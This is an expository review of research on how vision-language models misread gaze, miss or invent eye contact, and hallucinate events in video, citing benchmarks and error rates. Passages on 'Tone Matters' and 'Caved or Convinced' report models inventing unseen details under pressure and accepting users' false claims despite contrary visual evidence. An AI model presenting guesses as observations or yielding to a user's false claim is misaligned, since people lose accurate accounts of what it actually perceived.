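In the controlled photographs, these errors were linked to the direction of the man's head. GPT-5.2 was right 45% of the time when his head and eyes pointed the same way and 28% when they didn't. In sets of photographs that differed only in the direction of his eyes, it gave the same answer to every photograph in 58% of the sets, compared with about 20% expected by chance. When the model chose either the object his head faced or the one he was looking at, it chose the one his head faced 62% of the time if the objects were far apart and 52% if they were close together.

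Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B effectively ignore the eyes. The older GPT-4o also relied mainly on the head but responded somewhat to the eyes, so newer models are not necessarily better at using this cue. The results for GLM-4.6V, another open model, showed no clear pattern.

People did worse on photographs taken from the side, where eyes are harder to read. Most of the models did not, as would be expected if they were judging by the direction of the head, which is still visible from the side. GPT-5.2 did do worse on side views. It may be somewhat sensitive to the eyes, but it could equally have trouble judging the direction of a head in profile.

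GPT-5.2 relies more on head direction than on eye direction, but it also identifies head direction poorly. When the head and eyes pointed the same way, it was right only 45% of the time, while a model that identified head direction well would have been right nearly every time. Reliance on head direction therefore can't explain all of its errors.

### Other explanations for the errors

Zhang and colleagues considered several simpler explanations, including that the models could not match the names to the objects or that they misunderstood the task. To test the first, they listed the objects from left to right in the prompt, which raised accuracy by no more than two percentage points. To test the second, they told the models to focus on the eyes, or to find the face, then the eyes, then follow the line of sight. This made no significant difference for any model except one, where the difference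 was less than a point.

Low resolution is a more plausible cause of the errors, but raising it probably wouldn't help much with these photographs. People solved most of the earlier ones at 448 by 448 pixels, so those images contained enough detail. On 100 new photographs, GPT-5.2 got 39% right at that size, 34% at 896 by 896, and 39% at 1,024 by 1,024. The margins of error at the two larger sizes are about ten percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. It also didn't cover faces that fill only a small part of a video frame.

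The loss of detail when a model cuts a picture into patches is harder to rule out as a cause. Zhang and colleagues argue that it can't be the only cause, because Gaze-LLE, a vision model without a language model, also follows the head rather than the eyes. But Gaze-LLE also cuts pictures into patches, so both kinds of model might lose the detail of the eyes at that step.

A small training experiment gives better evidence on this point. Zhang and colleagues pooled all 2,260 photographs, trained Gaze-LLE on 70% of them and tested it on 20%. On photographs where the head and eyes pointed in different directions, its accuracy rose from 16% to 34%. Where they pointed the same way, it rose from 63% to 70%, with wide variation between runs. The model's design stayed the same, so the patches must have preserved at least some usable information about the eyes. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute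 the problem to the training data. Ordinary pictures rarely show eyes in detail, and the head usually points the same way as the gaze, so a model can learn to rely on the head.

The experiment supports that view but does not settle it, because Gaze-LLE is not a vision-language model and the same three people and the same objects appeared in both the training and the test photographs. After training, the model was right on about 98% of the photographs it had trained on but wrong on two thirds of the new ones in which the head and eyes pointed in different directions, so much of what it learned was evidently specific to the training photographs.

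The evidence is mixed on whether better models are solving the problem. Across the 111 models, Zhang and colleagues found almost no relation between accuracy and either size or release date, although they left models above 100 billion parameters out of the size comparison. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the two commercial models estimated gaze direction clearly better than the smaller open ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. Zhang and colleagues could not include Gemini 3 Pro because Google's request limits were too strict. Models may therefore be improving, but mainly those that have not yet been tested on the controlled photographs.

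### How two heads become eye contact

The controlled photographs contain one person and some objects, so they don't test eye contact directly. The step from one to the other is short, though. Suppose a model reports mutual gaze whenever two heads are turned toward each other. It will make both kinds of error:

| Heads | Eyes | Answer from the heads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned toward each other | Each person looks at the other's face | Yes | Correct |
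| Turned toward each other | One person looks at a toy beside the other's face | Yes | False event |
| One turned aside | Each person looks at the other's face, one of them sideways | No | Missed event |
| One turned aside | One person looks at a toy on the floor | No | Correct |

In the clip in the second row, the mother holds a toy beside her cheek. If the daughter sits 60 centimetres away and the toy is 15 centimetres to the side of her mother's face, the directions to the face and the toy differ by about 14°. That is smaller than the average gaze-direction error of either ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and barely larger than the 11° average error of a human annotator on the same kind of photographs. The comparison is loose, because those errors are angles in a flat picture and vary a great deal between pictures. But it shows that telling a look at the toy from a look at the face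 is difficult even for a model that tries to follow the gaze. A model that relies on head direction has less information, since the daughter can look from the face to the toy without moving her head.

A model can misjudge the mother's gaze in the same way, since she may be facing her daughter while looking down at the toy in her own hand.

Nobody knows how often people's heads and eyes point in different directions in everyday life. Zhang and colleagues point out that moving the eyes takes less effort than turning the head, so small mismatches are probably common, but they have no figures. Mismatches could be very common when people play with toys, because the toys are often close to somebody's face.

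People also infer gaze from the head when the eyes are hard to see. In one of the worked examples they wrote for their prompt, Wang and colleagues conclude that a child is looking at a woman's face because the child's head is tilted up toward her. This inference is sensible in a small picture and usually right. It becomes a problem when a model makes it with a toy in the way and reports the result as though it had seen the eyes.

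Judging eye contact by head direction would produce the pattern found in Qwen3-VL-8B, high recall with many false reports. People who look at each other usually face each other, but so do many people who aren't looking at each other. A general tendency to answer yes would produce much the same pattern. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by sorting the cases without eye contact by head direction. Head direction would be the more likely cause if the false reports were concentrated among pairs who face each other, and yes-bias would be more likely if they were spread evenly. Wang and colleagues do not publish this breakdown.

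### From single frames to moving video

A short look in a video can fall between two sampled frames. If a look lasts $d$ seconds and the model receives one frame every $s$ seconds, the probability that at least one frame shows it is $d/s$, up to a maximum of 1. For a 0.4-second glance, the probability is 0.4 at one frame per second, 0.8 at two frames per second, and about 0.04 with 32 frames spread over five minutes.

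Some early research on video used even fewer frames. In *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, Santavirta, Wu and Nummenmaa (2024) compared GPT-4V's ratings of 234 film clips on 136 social features with people's ratings. The people watched the clips, which averaged 10.5 seconds. GPT-4V could not take video directly, so it received two or four still frames and a transcript of the speech. In a clip of average length, four frames would catch a 0.4-second glance about 15% of the time. The close agreement they found between GPT-4V and people must therefore come mostly from things that stay visible for longer than a glance, or from the dialogue.

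Sampling more frames reduces the number of missed looks but can add false ones. If a system asks about each frame separately and reports eye contact when any answer is yes, a false positive rate of 5% per frame with independent errors would produce false reports in 40% of ten-second clips at one frame a second, and in 64% at two. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to be alike, so the real figures would be lower, but they would still rise with the number of frames. Requiring a yes in two successive frames would remove many false reports but, at one frame a second, would also remove every real look shorter than a second.

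A video-language model that receives all the frames together could in principle do better, because it could detect that a head turn continues past the face to a toy, or that one person looked up only after the other had looked away. Wang and colleagues expect motion to help in ambiguous cases but not to close the gap on its own, since specialist gaze models have so far gained little or nothing from it.

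No study seems to have measured how often current video-language models report false eye contact in video. Researchers build dedicated detectors for such footage, as in *Automated Detection of Mutual Gaze and Joint Attention in Dual-Camera Settings* (2026), but the error rates of these detectors are a poor guide to those of a general model.

The closest test of a general model concerns students looking at each other during group work. In *How Do Analytic Design Choices Shape MLLM-Based Detection of Non-Verbal Behaviors*, Zhou, Palaguachi and colleagues divided twenty minutes of classroom video of one group of four into 121 ten-second clips. Two trained coders marked 20 of the clips as showing a student looking at another student's face or body. The researchers then tested Molmo2-8B, an open model, on the same question, using two views from a 360-degree camera and four frame rates. Their prompt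 told the model to answer no whenever a behaviour was ambiguous or partly hidden.

Zhou and colleagues print accuracy and F1 in the paper itself. Accuracy gives the number of errors, and F1 then fixes how many of them are misses, so the other two rates follow, to within a few points. For the view from above the table, they are:

| Frames a second | Accuracy | F1 | Recall (calculated) | False positive rate (calculated) |
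|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 35% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 75% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 45% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 15% | 12% |

Going from one frame a second to two raised the false positive rate about sevenfold, and going to three reversed most of that increase. The clips were the same, so the students' behaviour cannot explain the change. An any-frame rule cannot explain it either, because it would produce a steady rise. The model's tendency to answer yes evidently changed with the number of frames, but the study does not explain why.

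In the front view, which shows the faces best, the model almost never reported a look. Its accuracy was 84% at every frame rate, about what it would get by always answering no, and its F1 never exceeded 0.23. In the view from above, where the eyes are mostly hidden, it reported looks far more often. Zhou and colleagues suggest that general models rely more on scene layout than on fine facial detail, which agrees with the results from photographs.

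An experiment with one group of students and one small model can't establish a general error rate, and looking at someone's face or body is a much looser criterion than mutual gaze. But the experiment does show that a single false positive rate may mean little for video, because the result can depend heavily on how many frames the model is given. The model seemed conservative at one frame a second, but at two it reported looks in most of the clips that had none.

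## How expectation supplies events the video does not show

When the sampled frames don't show whether two people looked at each other, a video-language model usually answers anyway, based on its prior expectations. These are often right, because ordinary events happen more often than strange ones. The model reports false events when the visual evidence is too weak to correct its expectations, because the event was brief, the relevant detail covers only a few pixels, or the event was unusual.

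### A strong prior and a blurred frame

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an expectation with evidence, shows how a model can be both confident and wrong. For an event $E$ and visual evidence $V$,

$$\frac{P(E\mid V)}{P(\text{not }E\mid V)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not }E)}\times\frac{P(V\mid E)}{P(V\mid \text{not }E)}.$$

In the clip where the mother holds a toy beside her cheek, the daughter is looking at the toy, but her eyes are blurred. If nine out of ten training descriptions of a smiling mother and daughter face to face include eye contact, the odds of eye contact start at 9 to 1. If the frame is twice as likely when the daughter is looking at the toy as when she is looking at the face, it halves the odds to 4.5 to 1, which is still an 82% probability of eye contact. A model that always writes its most probable answer will report eye contact in every clip like this one.

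A sharp close-up, fifty times as likely if she is looking at the toy, would bring the probability down to 15%. It would take four blurred frames to bring it below half, provided each added independent evidence, and neighbouring frames of a still head add little. A better prior would also prevent the error. With a prior of 5%, the rough figure for mothers and twelve-month-old infants, the same blurred frame gives a probability of less than 3%.

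These numbers are invented, and no model carries out the calculation explicitly. But training data probably does overstate how often people make eye contact, because people who caption videos describe what happens and rarely mention that, for example, a mother and daughter did not look at each other.

### Expectation or failure to see

A false report alone is not enough to tell whether the model failed to make out the eyes or made them out but followed its expectation anyway. A sharper picture would help only in the first case. One way to separate the two is to change a single detail of the picture and keep the rest the same. The clearest tests of this kind use still images, so they are better evidence of the mechanism than of how often it operates in video.

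*CounterCount* (2026) uses pairs of generated pictures, one showing a subject with its usual number of parts and the other showing it with an unusual number. Across 16 models, accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and most wrong answers gave the usual number. People were right nearly every time. A model that recognised the subject and gave the usual number without counting would score 100% on the ordinary pictures and 0% on the altered ones, so a high score on ordinary pictures is poor evidence that a model counted the parts.

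Accuracy on the altered pictures does not distinguish between the two causes either, but the follow-up experiments help. The models relied more on the image when the researchers pointed them to the relevant region, warned them that the number might be unusual, or let them reason first. This suggests that the models had received at least some of the evidence but had not used it.

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) draws the same conclusion from repeated sampling. When three models answered each question up to eight times instead of once, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose by 15 to 22 percentage points. This is weaker evidence, because a model that was only guessing would also sometimes be right in eight attempts. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that errors on altered pictures usually repeated the expected answer, especially in questions about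 counting and fashion, but its main prompt stated the usual expectation, which may have encouraged those errors.

*Perception Without Engagement* (2026) found that most models described both real and fabricated video clips faithfully, but largely ignored the clips when asked what had caused an event. A model can therefore describe footage accurately and still not use it to answer a question.

Invented events can also have causes other than expectation. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tested models on computer-rendered videos and found that they lost track of events as the number grew, missing some and inventing others. This looks more like a counting failure than an effect of expectation.

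### Scenes and objects

The objects in a scene can lead a model to expect the events that usually involve them. In *EventHallusion*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) attribute this to a language model learning from text which events are common, then learning from captioned pictures to associate those events with particular objects. In one of their examples, a girl and a bicycle are in view, but she is not riding it. Two open models, Video-LLaVA and ShareGPT4Video, answered that she was. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes a generated video in which a watermelon stays whole after being shot, but a model may report that it breaks.

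EventHallusion has 400 short videos and 711 questions. In the first group of videos, a rare event takes up the whole video, and three annotators had to agree that it was rare. The second group mixes rare and common events. The third group shows common events, but the question names a different common event that did not happen. The table gives the percentage of yes-or-no questions that each model answered correctly, for six of the eleven models.

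| | Common event, misleading question | Rare event throughout | Common and rare events mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 83.3 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.1 | 61.4 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4V | 92.2 | 57.9 | 79.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 71.6 | 49.1 | 70.5 |
| Video-LLaVA | 41.2 | 30.7 | 57.5 |
| ShareGPT4Video | 6.9 | 11.4 | 67.9 |

In the first two columns, the question always names something that did not happen, so the right answer is always no. A model that tends to say yes to any question would score low in both, and ShareGPT4Video apparently said yes to almost everything. The gap between the columns is therefore better evidence of expectation than a low score in either. Ten of the eleven models did worse on rare events than on misleading questions about common ones. GPT-4o answered all 102 misleading questions correctly but got 19 of the 114 about rare events wrong.

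The two groups contain different videos, though, and rare events may be harder to make out. To check this, Zhang and colleagues asked about the objects in the videos. The two models they tested answered these questions about as well as people did, and people also answered almost all the questions about events correctly. So the models did not overlook the bicycle, but they may still have failed to follow what the girl did with it. A test of eye contact would need a stricter check, because a model can recognise both faces without working out where either person is looking.

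Free descriptions were much less accurate. GPT-4o described the rare event correctly in 59% of the videos that showed only that event and in 42% of those that also showed a common one. The common event may make the model less likely to report the rare one, but the scores don't show whether the model replaced the rare event or left it out.

All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers still use the benchmark to test corrections. For example, *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to test one on Qwen3-VL-8B.

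### The storyline

Earlier events also create expectations. When a caregiver holds out a toy, a model may report that the child takes it even if she turns away, because taking it is the obvious next step.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *NOAH*, studied this kind of expectation by interrupting the story in 1,000 videos with a clip from another video. They inserted the clip at the start, in the middle or at the end, and its similarity to the rest of the video was high, medium or low. This gave nine versions of each video, or 9,000 in total, with an average length of 199 seconds. A language model compared each description with a list of the events in the video.

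Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 15 models, but 44% of its descriptions contained at least one invented or misinterpreted event, and it omitted 15% of the original events and 19% of the inserted ones. GPT-4o made such an error in 49% of its descriptions and omitted 26% of the original events and 40% of the inserted ones. An earlier Gemini model had added detail to the list of events, which may have favoured Gemini 2.5 Flash.

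These totals do not show that the storyline caused the errors, because models also make errors about unedited videos. For a controlled comparison, Lee and colleagues gave three models eight frames from the original video, then the same eight frames plus one from the inserted clip. They also tested the models on the inserted clip alone. All figures are percentages, and the result after insertion comes second.

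| | Described events that were false | Original events omitted | Inserted event omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 48.3 → 52.3 | 76.4 → 79.2 | 80.8 → 90.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 46.3 → 47.9 | 69.9 → 67.8 | 68.4 → 83.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 24.9 → 26.6 | 52.2 → 46.9 | 56.0 → 58.4 |

All three models invented more events after the insertion, but only by two to four percentage points, so most of their false events had another cause. Two of them omitted fewer of the original events, contrary to what the researchers expected. The omissions in the last column, which are the strongest apparent evidence that models drop whatever does not fit the story, may have happened because the models saw less of the clip. They saw eight frames of it when it stood alone and only one after insertion. A fair comparison would use the same number of frames both times.

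LLaVA-OneVision omitted inserted clips more often when they resembled the rest of the video. This is also hard to explain by storyline alone, because a model that dropped events that broke the story should have omitted the least similar clips most often. Perhaps similar clips are harder to distinguish from the footage around them.

A more direct test in NOAH uses 306 hand-picked events that would fit the story but did not happen. The model has to reject the false event and accept a real one from the same video. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 80% of these pairs right, Gemini 2.5 Flash 67% and GPT-4o 47%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Plausible false events evidently mislead some capable models, though the test has no implausible ones for comparison.

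### The model's own earlier words

One false statement in a description can lead to others. After writing "The girl looks up at her mother", a model is more likely to add "who smiles back", whether or not the mother smiled.

*Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (You, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calls this the snowball effect and distinguishes it from the effect of the prior. In the paper's opening example, LLaVA-OneVision describes pictures of a child and an adult at a sink and reports that the child squeezes out soap, picks up a sponge and washes a white bowl. The bowl is in the pictures, but nobody washes it.

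To study the role of expectation, researchers scored how often the actions in a description appear together in other captions. Descriptions without invented actions mostly scored between 0.05 and 0.15, while those with invented actions scored above 0.4. Invented actions therefore tend to be ones that usually accompany the real actions, as washing a bowl accompanies picking up a sponge. The score does not show where the association came from, because it is calculated from captions rather than the training data.

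The evidence from You and colleagues for the snowball effect is less direct. They divided each image sequence into ten parts and blurred or partly covered one part at a time. Damaging the first part increased invented actions the most, while damaging the last had almost no effect. They conclude that early mistakes grow as the model works through the sequence.

A video-language model normally receives all the frames before it writes its first word, so changing an early frame is not the same as changing an early word. In NOAH, inserting a clip at the end of a video changed Video-LLaVA's word probabilities most near the start of its description. To test the snowball effect directly, researchers could keep the video the same, start the model's description with either a true or a false sentence, and count the invented events that follow.

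The two studies also found different effects from sampling more frames. A study by You and colleagues found more hallucinated responses at two or three frames a second than at one, and more in longer videos. Lee and colleagues found that mPLUG-Owl3's share of false events fell from 37% with eight frames to 22% with 64. LLaVA-NeXT-Video improved up to 32 frames and then got slightly worse.

The two results may be compatible, because the studies sampled very different numbers of frames. In a NOAH video of average length, eight frames are about 25 seconds apart and 64 are about three seconds apart, so the extra frames show parts of the video that eight frames miss. At three frames a second, a ten-minute video supplies 1,800 frames, many of them nearly identical, and the model has to find the relevant ones. The studies also measured hallucination differently. You et al. counted responses that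 contained any hallucination, so a longer description has more chances to fail, while Lee et al. measured the share of described events that were false.

### What people say in the video

Speech can create an expectation about what the video shows. If a mother says "Look at me!", the child's obvious response is to look, and a model that reads the transcript may report a look that did not happen.

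In *MISID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,962 video segments from strategy games in which players lie about their roles and their words often conflict with their behaviour. When a player's words conflicted with the visible evidence, the models frequently ignored that evidence and described behaviour that matched the words. The study gives no rate for these invented descriptions.

Its scores do show that video was of little help. Models that received video identified the players' roles with an average accuracy of 34%, compared with 45% for models that received only text. The text included written descriptions of the players' behaviour, so these models had some visual information too. The averages also come from different sets of models. Three models appear in both sets, and they did only four to six points worse with video:

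| | Role accuracy with video | Role accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 51.9% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 53.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 13.5% | 17.3% |

Lower accuracy with video could come from inventing behaviour or from failing to interpret faces and gestures. Researchers could separate the two by showing a model the same clip with its real speech, with no speech, and with speech that implies a different action. Any change in its reports would have to come from the words. To test for false reports of eye contact, they could replace "Look at the truck!" with "Look at me!" in a clip where the child watches the truck throughout.

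### The question as a source of expectation

A question can suggest an event just by naming it. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tested how often this produces false alarms in surveillance video by asking four models with about seven billion parameters whether single frames showed a given crime. For each of the 50 videos that contained no crime, the models answered questions about 13 kinds of crime. People also checked 5,909 frames from 65 crime videos and marked whether the crime was visible.

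| | Yes answers, videos without crime | False positive rate, crime videos | Recall, crime videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.07% | 6.4% | 25.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.4% | 17.8% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 17.1% | 55.0% | 78.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 41.9% | 82.0% | 94.7% |

The four models differ far more in how often they answer yes than in how well they distinguish frames that show the crime from frames that don't. For each model, recall exceeds the false positive rate by 13 to 23 points. Qwen2.5-VL has few false positives mainly because it rarely answers yes, and it misses three quarters of the frames in which the crime is visible.

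Every model gave more false alarms on frames from crime videos than on frames from videos without crime, and Qwen2.5-VL's rate was about ninety times as high. Expectation may be part of the reason, since a frame from just before a robbery shows the same shop and the same people as the robbery itself. But the questions about the crime videos were also harder. Cavasin and colleagues asked about each crime video's own crime only, but asked about all 13 crimes for the videos without crime, including some that must have been absurd in the setting.

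They also worded the question in three ways. The plainest was whether the model saw, for example, an act of fighting. The second was whether it saw anything that "could be interpreted as" fighting, and the third was whether a human observer could reasonably conclude that the frame showed fighting-like behaviour or its consequences. With the second wording, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" on 80% of the hand-checked frames. Its recall was 17% and its false positive rate 14%, so it could hardly tell frames that showed the event from frames that did not. The averages imply a recall of about 53% and a false positive rate of about 20% for the other two wordings.

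Asking whether something "could be interpreted as" eye contact would cause a similar problem. That question covers more cases than asking whether eye contact happened, so some of the extra yes answers would be correct for the broader question. Studies that compare wordings need to keep the meaning the same.

In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how the pressure in a request affects how often models invent details. They generated 600 pictures, each missing the detail the model was asked for, such as a readable name on a badge. They asked three open models for the detail at five levels of pressure, from a neutral question to an order that forbade refusal. All three models invented the detail far more often at the second level than at the first. After that the pattern varied by model, with the rate falling at the third level for Qwen3-VL-8B, at the fourth for Qwen2-VL-7B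 and at the fifth for MiniCPM-V 2.6.

The rise from the first level to the second has little to do with tone, because the first prompt is a question about whether the detail is visible and the second is an instruction to transcribe it. In one example, a model first answered that the time on a clock was not visible. When the wording became firmer, it gave a typical time instead, about 10:10, and then added that advertisements often show clocks at this time.

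The question "When do they make eye contact?" assumes that eye contact happened, just as asking for the time on an unreadable clock assumes that the clock can be read. Asking first whether any eye contact is visible would at least allow for the answer "no".

A user may even state the answer. In *Caved or Convinced*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested claims about which of two events came first. They placed two short action clips in a longer video and made a second version with the clips swapped, so each claim was true of only one version. They then shifted the sampling times, keeping the number of frames the same, so that the model either received frames from both events or missed them.

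When the frames missed the events, the model received the same input for both versions and accepted true and false claims equally often. No model could have done better with that input. When the frames showed both events, five of the nine open models could identify the order, but four of those five still accepted the false claim. Only InternVL3 accepted true claims much more often than false ones.

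This study separates expectation from failure to see more cleanly than the other video studies here, because it controls both what the user says and what the model receives. It tests the order of clear actions lasting about two to four seconds, so it does not show how often a user's claim about a glance would override what the video shows. The same design could test that with one clip in which a child's gaze reaches the mother's face and another in which it stops at the toy.

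### Whether newer models still do this

Results from 2026 vary widely between models. *CDH-Bench* (2026) compares pictures that agree with common sense with pictures that contradict it. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 got 93% right on the ordinary pictures but 64% on the unusual ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such drop, with 88% right on the ordinary pictures and 90% on the unusual ones.

When the question listed several answers, Gemini and GPT-5.4 were both less accurate on the unusual pictures than on the ordinary ones. Gemini's accuracy fell from 89% to 82%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 95% to 59%. A list can show the model the expected answer. Multiple choice made questions about actions easier in VidHalluc, so it may help a model with a familiar event but mislead it about an unusual one.

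*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best commercial model scored about 60% on counter-intuitive pictures, compared with 96% for people. So the problem remains for still images, although its size depends heavily on the test.

The most recent evidence from video comes from *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which poses 1,721 questions about 598 silent videos of everyday activities, each at most a minute long. For 631 of the questions, the video shows nothing that bears on the answer. When simply asked for a brief answer, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra answered or guessed at 52% of these, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 61% and Qwen3-VL-8B at 89%. Without any video, GPT-6.1 Terra responded to 95% of the same questions and Gemini to 84%. The models evidently supply an answer by default, much as Qwen3-VL-8B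 reported mutual gaze without an image.

For another 429 questions, the video does not show the answer, but visible clues narrow it down. GPT-6.1 Terra gave an answer that fitted the clues 86% of the time but correctly presented it as a guess only 3% of the time. Its expectations were usually reasonable, so suppressing them altogether would lose useful answers. But a reader could not tell what the model had seen from what it had inferred.

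When the models were explicitly allowed to guess or refuse, the share of unanswerable questions that they answered or guessed at fell sharply, to 22% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 14% for Gemini. Accuracy on questions that the video did settle fell slightly, from 98% to 92% for GPT-6.1 Terra and from 97% to 96% for Gemini. GPT-6.1 Terra also refused 20% of the questions that it could have answered with a reasonable guess, and Gemini refused 35%.

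Even with that permission, GPT-6.1 Terra answered or guessed at 35% of the unanswerable questions about something in view but too small or blurred to identify. It did so for about 15% of those where the missing thing was out of frame or happened outside the clip. Gemini's rates were 25% and 8%. The questions were not about gaze, but a person's eyes in a wide shot are hard to make out for the same reason.

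## Events given to the wrong person, the wrong moment or nobody present

A description can be false even when everything it mentions appears in the video. Suppose Anna offers Ben a biscuit three seconds into a video, and Ben pushes it away at six seconds. If the model reports that Ben offers Anna a biscuit and she pushes it away, both children, the biscuit, the offer and the refusal are in the footage, but the event never happened. If the model gets the roles right but reverses the order, it reports that Ben pushes Anna's hand away before she offers him a biscuit, which makes the offer sound like an attempt to make peace.

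To describe the scene correctly, the model has to match each action to the right person and time. Both false versions would pass a check for whether the video contains Ben, a biscuit and a refusal. If four people each do one thing, only one of the 24 ways to match people to actions is right.

The visual tokens that reach the language model carry a position and a time, but no label identifying each person. To follow a person from frame to frame, the model has to rely on their hair, clothes and position, and position no longer helps after a cut.

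A model that confuses two people can also report eye contact that did not happen. Suppose a mother looks at her baby's face in one shot, and in the next the baby looks up at an aunt with similar hair. If the model mistakes the aunt for the mother, the two shots together seem to show the mother and baby looking at each other.

### Who did what

In *MESH*, Yang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested this with clips from a television series. They described people by their appearance, such as "a man wearing a red jacket", and turned each true statement about who did what into several false ones. Some false statements included a person or an action from another clip, and others swapped the actions of two people in the same clip.

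The models, mostly from 2024, did worse on the swaps than on the statements with outsiders. Similarly, they were fairly good at rejecting a speaker who was not in the clip, but much worse when the false speaker was somebody else in the conversation. A model can reject an outsider by checking whether anyone in the clip fits the description, but to reject a swap it has to match each action to the right person.

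InternVL2.5-78B, the best model, scored 90% overall on the easier questions and 73% on the harder ones, while GPT-4o scored 84% and 59%. The harder questions also covered fine details of clothing, so binding errors explain only part of the gap. Of the 15,089 yes-or-no questions about actions where the correct answer was "no", only 240 used swaps, so a model could confuse people constantly and still have a high average score.

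Yang and colleagues also tested how the choice of frames affects recognition of a person's detailed features. Qwen2-VL-7B was right 82% of the time with a single frame centred on the person, 76% with four consecutive frames, and 68% with four frames spread across the clip. All six models in this test did worse with spread frames than with consecutive ones. The models may have confused the person with others who appeared in the extra frames, but some of those frames may also have shown the person badly or not at all.

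For actions, extra frames usually helped. With 32 frames from around the action instead of one, LLaVA-Video-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 60% to 82%. This suggests sampling frames densely around the event rather than thinly across the whole video.

The survey by Huang and colleagues lists only three benchmarks that test whether models confuse people or scenes, and none focuses on gaze. Besides MESH, the three include EgoIllusion, in which a model may mistake the person wearing the camera for somebody else.

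### Marking a person with a box

Descriptions such as "the woman in green" are ambiguous when two women wear green, so researchers often mark people with boxes. Some draw a coloured box on the picture and ask about "the person in the red box". Others give the box's position in the question without marking the picture, using four numbers for its left, top, right and bottom edges.

Drawing a box around a person means the model doesn't have to convert coordinates into a location, but it changes the picture. A thick line can cover part of a face, and a thin one may be lost when the image is compressed into tokens. In video, the box also has to move with the person, which usually requires tracking software. If the software switches the boxes when two children cross paths, the model will answer about the wrong child even if it follows the instruction correctly.

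Written coordinates work only if the model can find the place they describe. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B coordinates from 0 to 1,000, the scale used in its training, and found that it reported a head in about 18% of the boxes without one. Changing the scale to run from 0 to 1 more than doubled that rate, to about 40%, as implied by the precision they report. The model recognised 94% of the real heads on both scales.

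The test cannot show whether the model found the right head. Its negative boxes never overlapped a head, and "yes" was correct for a positive box whichever person the model's answer was based on. If a mother and child sit cheek to cheek, a model that locates heads only roughly could pass this test and then answer about the wrong person.

Asking the model to describe the person in the box before asking about gaze would expose some of these mistakes. Asking the gaze question twice, with the order of the two boxes swapped the second time, is another check. The answer about mutual gaze should stay the same, while the answer about one-way looking should change if only one of the two is looking at the other. Even a correctly placed box identifies the person but does not help the model read the direction of their eyes.

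### Details moved from another event

In long videos, a model may describe one event with details from another. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ELV-Halluc*, tested this with about 4,800 questions on 200 videos, each made up of separate events, such as the items in a news broadcast. They call the error "semantic aggregation hallucination", in which the model recognises what is in the frames but assigns it to the wrong event.

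Each test item has three versions of a description. One is true, one contains a detail from elsewhere in the same video, and one contains a detail that appears nowhere in the video. The model has to classify each description as completely correct or not. Every description begins with the start and end times of the event, which identify the part of the video to use.

In one example in *ELV-Halluc*, Novak Djokovic plays a point against Stefanos Tsitsipas. One false version replaces Tsitsipas with Roberto Carballes Baena, who appears elsewhere in the video, and the other replaces him with Rafael Nadal, who does not appear in it. All five models shown accepted the version with Carballes Baena, but only one accepted the version with Nadal. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the error, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

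To measure that, they score each false description together with the true one, in pairs like VideoHallucer's. Let InAcc be the share of pairs the model gets right when the false detail comes from the same video, and OutAcc the share when it comes from outside. As *EVA* (2026) gives the formula,

$$\text{SAH ratio}=\frac{\text{OutAcc}-\text{InAcc}}{1-\text{InAcc}}.$$

The ratio is the model's failure rate on details from the same video minus its failure rate on outside details, divided by the first rate. If a model gets 60% of the outside pairs right but only 50% of the same-video pairs, its failure rates are 40% and 50%, and the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.50, or 20%. This means that a fifth of its failures on same-video details are beyond those it would have made with outside details.

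The ratio was 8.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5% for EVA, the system that first searches for the relevant part of a video. By this measure, most of their failures had little to do with where the false detail came from. The ratio is useful only alongside accuracy, because a model that accepted every description would get no pairs right and have a ratio of zero, the same as a perfectly robust model. EVA had the highest accuracy of the models in its comparison, so its low ratio does not come from failing everywhere. The best accuracy that Huang and colleagues list for the benchmark is 53%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 25% for random guessing.

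Models that were better at locating a described event in time tended to have lower ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation with general video understanding was only about 0.1. This fits the idea that the models use the wrong part of the video, but a correlation across a few related model families is not strong evidence of a cause.

Lu and colleagues also measured which frames Qwen2.5-VL-7B weighted most as it processed the descriptions. In the model's later layers, a false detail from the same video shifted this weight away from the correct event about twice as far as one from outside it. But for false actions, the two sources produced almost the same average shift, and by the published formula even the larger shifts are only about a tenth of a frame. The measurements therefore do little to explain why a model would attribute a wave or a glance from one event to another.

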